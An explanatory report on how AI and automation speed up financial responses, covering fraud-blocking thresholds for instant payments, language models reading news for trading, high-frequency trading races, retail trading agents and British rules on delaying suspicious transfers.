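# AI and faster automated response in finance: what speed gains and what it risks

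## What does AI take out of a financial reaction time?

Automated response in finance means that a computer system acts on an event without waiting for a person's approval. It might sell shares, block a payment, or disconnect a computer that an intruder has broken into. Banks, payment firms, brokers and exchanges have used such systems for decades, mostly with explicit rules written by programmers. They have since added artificial intelligence (AI), including models that learn from past cases what fraud tends to look like. More recently, they have added language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, which can read a news story and pick a trade.

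Firms want automated response to shorten their reaction time, which is the time from an event to when the response takes effect. A stolen card costs less if it stops working after a second than if it works until Monday. But a response that fast takes effect before anyone has checked it. AI helps systems notice events and decide what to do faster, but firms usually save more time by letting the system act before a person has looked. A firm can give that permission to even a very simple program.

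### Five steps

A response has five steps. The first is an event, such as a falling price or a thief logging in to someone's account. The second is detection, when a person or a system notices the event. The third is a decision about what to do, and the fourth is the action taking effect. The last is review, when a person checks whether the action was right.

AI helps most with detection, because there is far too much information for staff to read. *Security at network scale* (Fabara, 2026), by Visa's chief risk officer, describes a machine-learning system that checks billions of card transactions a year against more than 400 risk factors, each within milliseconds. AI also shortens decisions that depend on weighing many weak signs together. It doesn't change the event itself, and it does little to speed up the action, since orders and payments were electronic long before AI.

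Automation can take human review out of the reaction time. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect, so the time spent on review counts towards the reaction time. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene, but actions take effect without approval, so any review comes afterwards. Suppose detection takes ten seconds and an analyst then takes twenty minutes to approve the response. A better model that detects the problem in a tenth of a second cuts the reaction time by less than 1%, while dropping the approval cuts it by more than 99%.

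*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) models this formally by separating what an agent proposes from what it does. Approval rules, limits and checks sit between the two, so the same proposal from two agents can reach the market at very different speeds and sizes. There is pressure to require fewer approvals. In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) called a human in the loop for every agent action "unlikely to be realistic".

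### One payment, handled twice

Suppose a thief has a customer's banking password and orders a transfer of €4,000. If the bank relies on staff to check transfers, this one goes on a review list because the payee is new. Forty minutes later, an analyst reads the account's history, rings the customer, learns that the customer didn't order the transfer, and cancels it. This works only because the money has not yet been sent. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), banks used to bundle transfers and submit them at set times, which left hours to catch a bad one.

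The same regulation requires banks in the euro area to offer instant transfers that reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the order. That is too fast for an analyst to check, so the bank automates the decision. A model compares the transfer with the customer's habits and scores how likely it is to be fraud, and a fixed rule blocks any transfer that scores above a chosen threshold. Security Boulevard's *Fraud Prevention Is a Latency Game* (2026) puts the usual time limit for the whole fraud decision, including data lookup, at 50 to 100 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and Mastercard (2024) gave a time of under 50 milliseconds for the model that improves its own fraud score. The block keeps the money from reaching the thief, and an analyst reviews the case in the morning.

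If the customer did order the transfer, as a deposit on a flat, the system blocks it just as quickly, and somebody else may have the flat by morning. False positives like this, where the system treats a harmless event as harmful, can easily outnumber real catches. When banks screened each transfer against sanctions lists, checks showed that the large majority of flagged transfers involved nobody on the lists. Banks had no time to check instant transfers, so they rejected the flagged ones. The European Union dealt with this without faster technology, by requiring banks to compare their customers with the asset-freeze lists at least once a day instead of screening every transfer for that purpose. That check no longer has to fit into the ten seconds allowed for an instant transfer.

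### Orders, liquidity and market makers

A wrongly blocked payment mostly hurts the payer and the recipient, but a wrong order on an exchange also changes the price for everyone else.

An order is an instruction to buy or sell. Many orders name a worst acceptable price, and the exchange keeps those it cannot yet match in a list called the order book. Suppose the book for a share holds offers to sell 500 shares at $10.00, 500 at $10.01 and 1,000 at $10.05. A buyer who wants 400 shares pays $10.00 for each. A buyer who wants 1,200 uses up the first two offers and takes the last 200 shares at $10.05, moving the price by half a percent. This movement is called price impact. Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far, and it can vanish. If the sellers at $10.00 and $10.01 withdraw their offers, even the buyer of 400 shares pays $10.05 for each.

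Market makers supply much of this liquidity. These firms post a price at which they will buy and a higher one at which they will sell, and earn the difference. By the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade in tiny fractions of a second, had taken over this job on most venues, according to Aldridge (2026) in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. Market makers worry most about stale quotes. When news changes the value of a share, the posted price is wrong, and other firms rush to trade at it before the market maker can cancel it.

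*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured those rushes using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015. The messages included failed attempts, which ordinary market data leave out, so the study could identify who lost as well as who won. In the typical race the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and each of the largest London stocks had about one race a minute. The data are old, but *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of futures trading on the American exchange CME, found gaps of a similar scale between transactions. Races are its leading explanation for those gaps, but it could not confirm this because its public data do not show who lost.

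### Three kinds of system

None of those races needs AI as most people now use the word. Gong sorts financial automation into three generations, which automate first rules, then predictions, then whole workflows. Firms run all three side by side, but the three generations fail in different ways.

Fixed-rule automation carries out instructions that a person wrote in advance, such as "sell if the price falls below $9" or "split this order into a hundred small ones". It follows the rule for as long as the condition holds, whether or not the rule still makes sense.

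Machine-learning scoring uses a model trained on past cases to estimate, for example, the chance that a new payment is fraudulent or that a borrower will default. The score has no effect until a person or a rule acts on it. Gong writes that people remained responsible for deciding whether and how to act on such outputs. That fairly describes lending or portfolio management, but not instant payments, where a payment is refused automatically if its score crosses a fixed threshold, and nobody has time to object.

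In an AI trading agent, a language model decides what to buy or sell and can place the orders. It can respond to situations nobody wrote a rule for, but it can also misread them. Gong thinks most real agents still work within set limits, with people handling the exceptions. Breeden said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research. Retail customers seem to have moved faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites the broker Robinhood's report of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026.

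Most recorded market accidents belong to the first kind. The best known is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within the same afternoon. Min and Borch attribute such crashes to competing trading programs responding to the same market data, so that one program's failure can set off the others. A commentary in Lawfare blames the Flash Crash on a few algorithms that "misread" the market, while Aldridge, drawing on later research, concludes that high-frequency traders made it worse but didn't start it. Lawfare also lists an overnight fall of 6% in the British pound in 2016, which analysts attributed to algorithmic trading, and The Conversation lists further crashes up to January 2019. Trading firms keep their code private, and some of those programs may well have contained a learned component. But these crashes all happened before anyone let language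 models trade, so they are indirect evidence about what agents would do.

### How long things take

The fastest trading happens on specialised chips in the exchange's data centre. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, gives the record as 13.9 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) from the last piece of market data a decision needs to the first piece of the resulting order. Even small language models need hundreds of milliseconds to produce an answer, as *Agentic Trading* (2026) points out, so high-frequency firms use rules, precompiled tables of decisions or very small neural networks.

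| What is timed | Time | Type of system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record from market data to order | 13.9 nanoseconds | Programmed chip, no language model | *Exstill* |
| Winner's lead in a typical race on the London exchange | 5–10 microseconds | High-frequency trading programs | Aquilina and colleagues |
| Fraud decision on a digital payment | 50–100 milliseconds | Machine-learning scoring plus a rule | Security Boulevard |
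| One decision by a mid-sized language model in a simulated market | 0.71–1.30 seconds | Single language model | *Exstill* |
| Arrival of an instant euro transfer | 10 seconds at most | Legal limit | European Union |
| One decision by TradingAgents | Over 240 seconds | Team of language-model agents | Wang and Saxena |
| A person's check of a flagged payment | Minutes to hours, as a rough guide | Staff | European Union, only for its being impossible within the instant-transfer limit |

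The rows don't all measure the same thing. The London figure is a winning margin, and the firms' full reaction times were longer. The figure for TradingAgents, a widely copied research design, leaves out the time to send an order, because the released code stops at the decision.

TradingAgents is slow because its language-model agents, which play the parts of analysts, researchers, a trader and risk managers, debate before they settle on a trade. Wang and Saxena timed five complete runs with the smallest model and the shortest reasoning that the software supports, and the median was still over four minutes. A person who already knows what to do can click "sell" much sooner. At the 2015 rate, about four races would occur in each large London stock in that four minutes.

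For a fund that trades once a day, a four-minute delay before an ordinary purchase is harmless, but it matters once prices are falling and only the agent can cut the position. Wang and Saxena put the sufficient reaction time in a market shock at about ten seconds, even for daily trading. TradingAgents takes at least 24 times as long. A design with a single quick model might react in time.

### What a second is worth

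A rough relation connects these times to money:

loss ≈ rate of damage × time until someone or something stops it

In 2000, a fake press release about Emulex, an American technology company, cost it $2.2 billion in 16 minutes, a case that Wang and Saxena use in their tests. At that rate, close to $140 million a minute, a halt after four minutes would have limited the loss to about $550 million. A fast and correct response reduces the loss by shortening the time over which it builds up. The halt can come from a member of staff, a kill switch (a control that stops a system from acting and cancels its outstanding orders) or a circuit breaker (a rule that halts trading after a large price move).

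A fast but wrong response increases the first factor, the rate of loss. Suppose a clerk with a mistaken instruction sends two bad orders a minute, each losing $10, and a supervisor notices after five minutes. The firm loses $100. A program with the same instruction might send 1,000 orders a second and lose $3 million before the supervisor notices, also after five minutes. The American broker Knight Capital had an accident of this sort in 2012. Wrongly blocked payments add up in the same way. The total is the number of harmless payments refused each minute, multiplied by the minutes until somebody corrects the threshold.

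The relation is only approximate because the rate of damage is rarely constant. Min and Borch report that the 2010 Flash Crash took $1 trillion off market values in less than half an hour, most of it in under five minutes. Averaged over thirty minutes, the loss was about $33 billion a minute, but in the worst stretch it was more than $100 billion a minute. A supervisor who needed ten minutes to work out what was happening could have missed that stretch.

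## Does AI react to market news faster, and does the speed pay?

A trader who understands an announcement before everyone else can buy or sell at the old price. Prices seem to adjust to text faster than they did ten years ago, though the best-known evidence for this is thin. Reacting faster than a person is usually not enough to profit from public news, because prices have often already moved.

### From a text to an order

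Suppose a retailer announces that its profits will fall short of its forecast, and a trading system receives the announcement along with dozens of articles repeating it. The system first has to work out which company each text is about and whether it contains anything new. Without the check for new information, it might sell several times on the same bad news. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, grouped 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 American shares into stories and found that 55% were follow-up coverage of a story already running.

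Next, a model turns the text into something a trading rule can use. Older systems followed fixed rules, counting words from lists of positive and negative terms. Kargarzadeh and colleagues instead trained a small language model to copy the labels a larger one had given. The small model sorted articles into 17 types, such as earnings results or product launches, at a rate of 125 to 160 articles a second on a laptop.

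*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models up to six news items at a time, along with facts about the company and the market, such as the share's recent performance and whether an earnings report was due. The models predicted how the share would perform over the next five trading days, on a nine-level scale that starts at a very large fall. Like a machine-learning scoring system, they returned a probability for each level and wrote no text, at a cost of a few cents per thousand decisions.

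The rule has to account for how far the price has already moved. Suppose the model expects the retailer's shares to fall by 3%. If they have already dropped 2.8% in early trading, and selling would cost 0.3% in fees and price impact, the system should do nothing. If enough of the expected fall remains, the rule sets a number of shares and a worst acceptable price, a separate check compares the order with the firm's limits, and the order goes to the exchange. An AI trading agent would also leave the decision to the language model, and might let it look up more information first, which takes longer.

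Most of what company filings and central bank texts contain is old or expected, so a system also has to compare them with earlier filings or with what traders expected. According to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), investors use AI to find what has changed in a company's filings from year to year. Some companies have responded by wording their filings so that a model is more likely to miss or understate bad news. Prices respond to the gap between a central bank's text and what traders expected, so a system that reads the text correctly can still trade the wrong way if it has misjudged the expectation.

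### The Federal Reserve minutes

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes the minutes of its interest-rate meetings eight times a year. The minutes are long and dense, and everybody gets them at the same moment, so they are a natural test of reading speed. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) used them this way in chapter 3 of its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*.

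IMF staff tracked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for the first 45 seconds after each release. They divided the early price change by the change after 15 minutes, so a value of 0.3 means the index had already made 30% of its 15-minute move, and a negative value means it had first moved in the opposite direction. The early change matched the 15-minute change more closely after the arrival of large language models than before. *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient* (2024), a shorter IMF article, reports that the direction of the move after 15 seconds once seemed unrelated to the direction after 15 minutes, but that the two have agreed more consistently since 2017.

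There are only 15 releases in each group, because the staff left out any after which the index had moved by 0.2% or less at the 15-minute mark. A few unusual releases could therefore change the result. The test also divides the releases at an odd point, the 2017 publication of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. ChatGPT didn't appear until November 2022, so for the first five years of the "after" period, few traders can have had a language model that understood the minutes well. Faster data feeds, better word-counting programs or minutes that were easier to interpret might explain the change. Nobody can tell from index prices who traded or what software they used. The test is weak evidence that markets now process the minutes faster, and even weaker evidence that language models are the reason.

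A better clue that AI affects trading on news comes from ChatGPT outages. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study of share trading during them. Trading volume fell significantly during outages, and it fell more for companies that had released news just before or during them. Short-run price impact and price swings also fell, which the researchers interpret as a drop in informed trading. Outages are presumably unrelated to any particular company's news, so this comes closer to showing cause and effect than a comparison of two periods does. But the finding is mostly about people asking a chatbot for help, and it doesn't show how much time they saved or that any system traded without them.

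### What is left to earn

Newer tests mostly use company news, which supplies thousands of events, compared with the IMF's thirty. They also address the harder question of whether someone can make money by using a machine to read the news.

At 9:15 a.m. New York time, Dehkordi and colleagues had their models read the news about a company that had come out since the previous day's close. They split the share's move that day into two parts, from the previous close to the market's opening and from the opening to the next close. Someone who reads the news at 9:15 and buys at the open can earn only the second part. The test covered 13,748 cases from January to July 2026, and the researchers decided how to analyze them before seeing how prices had moved.

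They measured success by the correlation, across companies each day, between the models' readings and the price moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For three commercial models, the correlation with the overnight move was between 0.074 and 0.077, which is small but evidently more than noise. The correlation with the move after the opening was about zero, because the price already reflected the information in the models' readings by the time the trader could buy at the open.

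The models were no better at detecting whether the market had overreacted. When they classified a reaction as too small, the price didn't keep moving in the same direction. This weakens the case for the trading rule described earlier, which depends on an accurate estimate of how much of the move is left.

The researchers also trained their own model, which looked promising at first. Its correlation with the whole day's move fell from 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.020 in the 2026 test, and the latter figure could be chance. None of the trading strategies they had specified in advance held up after trading costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried. Many encouraging results come from tests on past data without such precautions, and this drop is a reason to distrust them.

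All the models came out after the 2026 test period, so they could have memorised what happened to the shares. The researchers hid company names to prevent this, but the commercial models could still pick the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%. Memorisation may therefore have inflated the overnight result, but it can't easily explain the failure after the opening, because it should have helped there too. Several of the researchers work at private AI or trading firms, one of which produced the news feed, so they had little commercial reason to want this answer.

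The test can't rule out that faster traders made money. The overnight move includes trading after the close and before the opening, so a firm that read the retailer's announcement at 7:30 and traded at 7:31 may have made a large profit. The test does suggest that slower readers trade too late to profit. *Extracting the Structure of Press Releases for Predicting Earnings Announcement Returns* (2025) tested portfolios based on the wording of companies' earnings announcements and also describes its results as consistent with an efficient market, in which public text alone leaves no abnormal profit.

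Kargarzadeh and colleagues looked at a longer stretch of time. Across all news with a clear direction, shares had moved 0.58% in that direction by the close of publication day, counting from five trading days earlier. Twenty trading days later only 0.20% of the move remained. Rumours show the pattern most clearly. Shares moved 0.36% on the day of a rumour and 0.01% on the day of the later report that the study linked to it. (Some rumours are false, and a later section deals with systems that trade on those.)

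Part of this early movement is only apparent, because journalists also write about price moves that have already happened. When the researchers counted only the first report of each story, the move up to and including the day of earnings news shrank from 1.41% to 1.02%. They also used daily prices, so they can't tell a one-second reaction from a three-hour one.

Share prices absorb some news slowly. After news with hard numbers in it, such as earnings and dividends, shares kept drifting in the direction of the news for weeks, compared with similar shares that had neutral coverage. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, found that an outlook score for each company was associated with its share returns over the following month, even after allowing for standard explanations of returns. They attribute this to the difficulty of piecing together information scattered over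 many documents. If they are right, AI may be more useful to a patient investor who reads everything than to one who tries to read headlines before others do. Trading costs can still wipe out the gains from such a pattern, as they did for Dehkordi and colleagues.

### Who gains from a microsecond

A trader can profit from being first even when nobody else benefits. Suppose news raises the value of a share from $10.00 to $10.10 while a market maker is still offering 500 shares at the old price. The first trader to buy them gains $50 at the market maker's expense. If a rival had been ten microseconds faster, it would have gained the $50 instead, and the price would have reached $10.10 at practically the same moment. It can therefore make sense for each firm to spend heavily on those ten microseconds, even though correcting the price that much sooner doesn't change companies' investment decisions,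 such as whether to build a factory.

Cutting reaction time from 15 minutes to 15 seconds is worth more, because anyone who trades in between gets a price closer to the right one. But correct prices are valuable mainly because people base decisions on them, and few of those decisions happen within 15 minutes.

The London study by Aquilina and colleagues measured trading races decided in microseconds, most of which require no reading. For example, a change in the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago makes quotes for related investments around the world out of date. Exchanges handle messages one at a time, so one firm wins even if all of them see the signal at the same instant and have identical equipment. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but the firm won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

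A race is worth about £2 on average, and around a fifth of races lose money within a second. But in each of the largest London shares, races happen about once a minute and add up to roughly £1,000 a day. They made up 22% of trading volume in those shares, or 44% under the loosest definition of a race that the researchers tried. Six firms won 82% of the races.

Other investors pay for these races indirectly, because a market maker who expects to lose some of them charges everyone a little more by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at about half a basis point, or 0.005% of the amount traded, which is £50 on a trade of £1 million. The cost of trading in their data was only about three basis points, so they calculate that ending the races would cut it by 17%. They put the total at stake in the world's share markets at about $5 billion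 a year, but this figure is the least certain because it is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in London in 2015.

Fast traders can fairly reply that investors are much better off than when people shouted orders across a trading floor. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has, on the whole, clearly lowered the cost of trading. The IMF chapter reviews research that similarly found that trading by algorithm makes it easier to buy and sell and helps prices reflect information, though it can also make prices swing more over short periods. IMF staff also found that sudden jumps in the prices of individual American shares became rarer between 2007 and 2024. They take this as a sign that algorithms may have helped, but much else changed in those years.

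The two claims are compatible. Most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, and around 2011 firms still measured their speed in thousandths of a second. So investors' savings probably came from automation in general, not from the latest microsecond gains in speed. Aquilina and colleagues favour a proposal that would keep automation but remove the advantage of arriving a few microseconds early. The exchange would collect orders for a brief interval and match them all together in an auction.

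Language models are still far too slow for these races, but they might create new, slower ones. If many firms had models that could interpret a central bank statement equally well, the profit would go to the firm whose model finished first, and firms would have the same reason to overspend on speed. A later section discusses whether the models would reach the same conclusions.

### How far firms and customers have gone by late 2026

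Machine learning is already routine in professional trading. Trading firms told the Dutch markets regulator, cited in the IMF chapter, that 80% to 100% of their algorithms used it, explicitly or implicitly. That range includes programs that only produce a score for other software to use, so it is weak evidence of how many systems decide and trade on their own.

The evidence on AI trading agents is patchier. Breeden said that trading firms mostly keep autonomous AI to lower-risk work, but that this could change quickly. The statement about current use is based on a review by market practitioners, not a regulator's count of systems. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reported in November that nearly half of surveyed firms were using generative AI in production, but this could include firms that only use it to summarise research notes.

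Professional traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) don't expect agents to replace them soon, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They know the work, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes major American banks putting agents to work in trading, treasury and wealth management. These reports may not conflict, since an agent can work in a trading department without permission to place orders. In 2024, every participant the IMF consulted expected to keep a human in the loop for another three to five years, especially for large investment decisions, and nothing in the 2026 reports clearly contradicts that expectation.

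Retail brokers are less cautious. Robinhood first let customers connect their own AI agents in May, and on September 29 it reported that they had since opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day (Robinhood, 2026). That is about 200 daily uses per account, but a use can be as minor as looking up a price, so this is not a count of trades. Robinhood didn't disclose how many of the accounts were active, how much money they held or how often customers approved the trades. The figures are evidence of demand for trading agents, but not of an effect on share prices.

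The same announcement introduced agents inside Robinhood's own app. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that millions of users would be able to have one, although the company described them as "coming soon" to eligible American customers. These agents can spend only the money in a separate account. By default the customer has to approve each trade, but they can turn that setting off at any time. Robinhood also plans to offer standing instructions, called Loops, which an agent will carry out repeatedly around the clock, so it could trade while a customer who has turned approval off is asleep.

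## When should a payment be blocked before anyone has looked at it?

A bank that spots a fraud too late has usually already sent the money, so banks let software block payments before anyone reviews them. Banks must choose how suspicious a payment has to look before the software blocks it. The right threshold depends on how the cost of missing a fraud compares with the cost of blocking a legitimate payment, and banks know much more about the first cost than the second.

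### From the tap to the answer

Suppose a customer taps a card to pay €60 in a supermarket. The terminal sends the card number, amount, shop and time through the card network to the customer's bank. The bank's system adds what it has on file, such as how much the customer usually spends, where, and when they last paid. For online payments and transfers, it can also use information about the device and whether the customer has paid this payee before. A model scores the payment from this data, and a fixed rule compares the score with a threshold, usually within the 50 to 100 milliseconds mentioned earlier.

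Few of these inputs mean much alone, because honest people also travel, buy new phones and pay strangers. A new phone, a new payee and a transfer of nearly the whole balance are much more worrying when they all occur within five minutes. *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that 70% of American financial institutions surveyed compared payments with customers' past behaviour and 61% used machine learning or AI. These figures don't show how many institutions let the software refuse a payment by itself.

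The system approves the payment, refuses it or holds it for a person to check. Holds are mainly for transfers, because a shop wants an answer while the customer is at the till.

All this works best against a thief who is pretending to be the customer. In authorised push payment fraud, the fraudster tricks the real customer into sending the money, so the password, the phone and the confirmation are all genuine. The bank has to detect the manipulation from other signs, and staff can miss those too. According to PYMNTS, a lawsuit over a $390,000 scam alleges that employees of the American bank PNC overlooked warnings during two transactions on consecutive days.

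### Ten seconds, and then the money is gone

An instant euro transfer must be completed within ten seconds, which is too short for an analyst to check it. The fraud software has even less time, because the messages between the banks and any checks by the payee's bank must fit into the same ten seconds. The payer's bank also can't leave the transfer pending while an analyst reviews it. If the payee's bank hasn't confirmed within ten seconds that the money is available, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account as if the transfer had never happened.

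Once the money arrives, the recipient can spend it or send it on. Fraudsters often use mule accounts, whose holders receive stolen money and pass it to the next account, perhaps at another bank. With instant transfers, each step can take seconds. By the time the victim calls the bank, several other banks may have to cooperate to find what is left. The preamble to the European Union regulation cites the difficulty of recovering money as a reason for banks to catch bad transfers before they go out.

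The regulation also requires some checks before the time limit for the transfer begins. When a customer enters a payee's details, the bank must compare the name with the account number and warn of any mismatch before the customer can authorise the transfer. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the real one. Customers can also set a maximum amount per transfer or per day, and the bank must refuse anything above it. Neither check needs AI, but both have gaps. A victim who expects to pay a particular stranger will see that stranger's name and carry on. Customers can change their limit at any time before placing a payment order, so a thief who controls the account may be able to raise it unless the bank asks for further proof of identity.

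### Where to put the threshold

Call the probability that a payment is fraudulent *p*. Let *L* be the loss if a fraud goes through, and *C* the cost of stopping an honest payment, including the customer's trouble. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of *pL*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, since blocking does harm only if the payment was honest. Blocking is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

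p > C / (C + L)

If a missed fraud costs €1,000 and a wrong block costs €20, the bank should block a payment when the probability of fraud is above 20/1,020, or about 2%. This means blocking even a payment that is 97% likely to be honest. If a missed fraud costs only €40, the threshold rises to 33%. A bank that uses one threshold for every payment will therefore stop too many small payments or too few large ones.

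The formula needs a real probability of fraud, and the model's raw score may not be one. About 2% of the payments that the model scores at 2% should turn out to be fraudulent. This is hard to check for payments the bank refuses, because they never become a completed fraud or a completed purchase.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank handles one million payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest payments.

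| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 4,999 | 994,801 | 999,800 |
| Total | 5,179 | 994,821 | 1,000,000 |

About 28 of every 29 payments the system blocks are honest, even though it looks accurate. Honest payments are so much more common than frauds that wrongly blocking a tiny share of them far outnumbers the frauds caught, even when the system catches nearly all of those. The term "false positive rate" can therefore mislead. Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* defines it as the share of legitimate payments that a system declines, which is 0.5% here, but other people use it for the share of flags that are wrong, which is 96.5% for the same system.

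If each fraud costs €1,000 and each wrong block costs €20, the bank prevents €180,000 of losses at a cost of about €100,000. If the average fraud is €500, it prevents only €90,000 and would do better to switch the system off. With €1,000 frauds, halving the wrong blocks would save about €50,000, while catching the 20 frauds it misses would save only €20,000. Even a system that saves money overall may block too many payments. On average, 3.5% of blocked payments are fraudulent, but they may include some near-certain frauds and thousands of payments below the 2% threshold. The bank should release the payments below the threshold.

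The invented base rate is realistic. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), which the British Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, found that authorised scams took £116 of every £1 million sent through the country's instant payment system. That is 0.012% by value, compared with the example's 0.02% by number. The example's 0.5% rate of wrong blocks is probably too high for everyday card payments, because a customer who makes 200 payments a year would have about one blocked wrongly each year. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* found that only about one American consumer in 15 had a legitimate payment declined as suspected fraud in 2017. People forget some declines, but surely not enough to explain the difference.

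### What a central bank experiment found

Real fraud data are confidential, and nobody knows how much crime is missing from them. BIS Innovation Hub's *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems* avoided both problems by using artificial data. It describes Project Hertha, a joint project of the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The researchers simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. They added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, so that about 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were criminal.

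Each simulated bank had full data on its own customers but none on accounts elsewhere. The payment system had data on transfers between all the banks, but only basic details such as the time, the amount and coded account identifiers. Every detection system had to flag 1% of accounts, so none could look better simply by flagging more. The banks found 44% of the criminal accounts and the payment system found 39%. When the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. For types of scheme absent from the training data, adding the scores raised the share found from 33% to 41%.

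Since about 1% of accounts were criminal and each system flagged 1%, a system that found 44% of the criminal accounts must have been wrong in about 56% of its flags. The combined system would still have been wrong in about half of its flags. That error rate is acceptable if a flag starts an investigation, as the researchers intended, but it would be alarming if a flag froze the account.

The payment system's model could also be set to flag only the 500 riskiest accounts, and at that setting just 5% of its flags were wrong. By a rough calculation from the share of accounts flagged, that would catch only about a fifth of the criminals. At the setting that caught 51% of them, 73% of the flags were wrong.

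These results came from a model trained on known cases. The researchers also tried one that only looked for odd patterns. It found 6% of the criminal accounts, compared with 39% for the trained model. Between 92% and 95% of its flags were wrong, because honest people often do odd things with money too.

Hertha is better evidence about finding mule accounts than about stopping payments, because its models searched accounts for laundering and didn't have to produce a result within milliseconds. Experts also designed the criminal schemes, so real criminals may be harder to catch. The project shows that access to more of the payment network helps a bank only modestly, and that the choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of data.

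### What a short hold changes

Suppose the bank in the example can hold a suspicious transfer for a few hours while an analyst calls the customer. A hold costs an honest customer €2, compared with €20 for a block, because the payment still goes through that day. Each hold also costs €5 in staff time, whether or not the payment is honest. If the analyst always reaches the right answer and a missed fraud still costs €1,000, the cheapest policy is to release payments with a fraud probability below 0.7%, hold those between 0.7% and 72%, and block the rest. The bank would then hold most of the payments it would otherwise have blocked.

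If the analyst misses 30% of the frauds, holding the payment is the cheapest choice only when the chance of fraud is between about 1% and 4%. Above that, the bank should block at once, because a hold is valuable only if the analyst uses the extra time to find out whether the payment is fraudulent.

Deciding when to block a scam payment is difficult because many victims trust the fraudster more than the bank. The Independent describes cases from a review of romance fraud by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. One victim told bank staff about plans to send cryptocurrency to Iraq, because a "partner" in the military supposedly accepted nothing else. Another made 403 payments over a year and lost more than £72,000. Those payments averaged about £180, so the bank has to add them up to detect the danger. A model that scores each one separately registers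 only a small possible loss and, after the first few, a familiar payee.

### The British power to delay

Since October 30, 2024, British law has let banks delay a suspicious transfer until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. According to the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), the bank must have reasonable grounds, based on facts, to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer, and must have them by the end of the first business day after it receives the order. An unusual payment justifies only further questions, which fits the poor results of Hertha's search for odd patterns.

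The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the payee's bank. It must release the money as soon as it establishes that the payment should go ahead. It must also tell the payer about the delay and the reason for it by the end of the next business day, unless telling them would be unlawful or the bank suspects they are involved in the fraud. During the delay, the money stays in the payer's account and earns interest, but the payer can't spend it.

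This legal test is stricter than the arithmetic above. In the example, a payment with a 2% chance of being fraudulent would be worth holding, but that chance alone would hardly be reasonable grounds for suspicion. A bank has about a day to find better evidence or release the payment.

The bank must compensate the payer for interest and charges that the delay causes, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not for wider losses. If someone loses a flat because their deposit was delayed, the bank owes nothing for that loss. Wrongly stopping a payment therefore costs the bank less than it costs the customer, and a bank that minimised only its own costs would stop too many payments.

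Competition gives banks a reason to block fewer payments, because customers annoyed by wrong declines may switch to another card. According to Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024), customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. Visa sells fraud-scoring technology, so it has an interest in making wrong declines look expensive.

### Did British banks stop more fraud?

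On October 7, 2024, three weeks before the power to delay took effect, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of authorised scams, up to £85,000 per claim. In the formula, this raised *L* for banks that had previously left the loss with the customer. That gave them a reason to stop more payments, and they did. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), the technical report of the same evaluation, quotes one firm as saying it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before".

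Scam losses on the instant payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, between April–December 2023 and the nine months from October 2024. As a share of the money sent, they fell by 36%, from £181 to £116 per £1 million. The evaluators think the reimbursement rule was a key cause, partly because the firms with the highest fraud rates improved most. But firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway, which weakens that evidence. The power to delay payments arrived at almost the same time as the rule, so the figures can't show how much it contributed.

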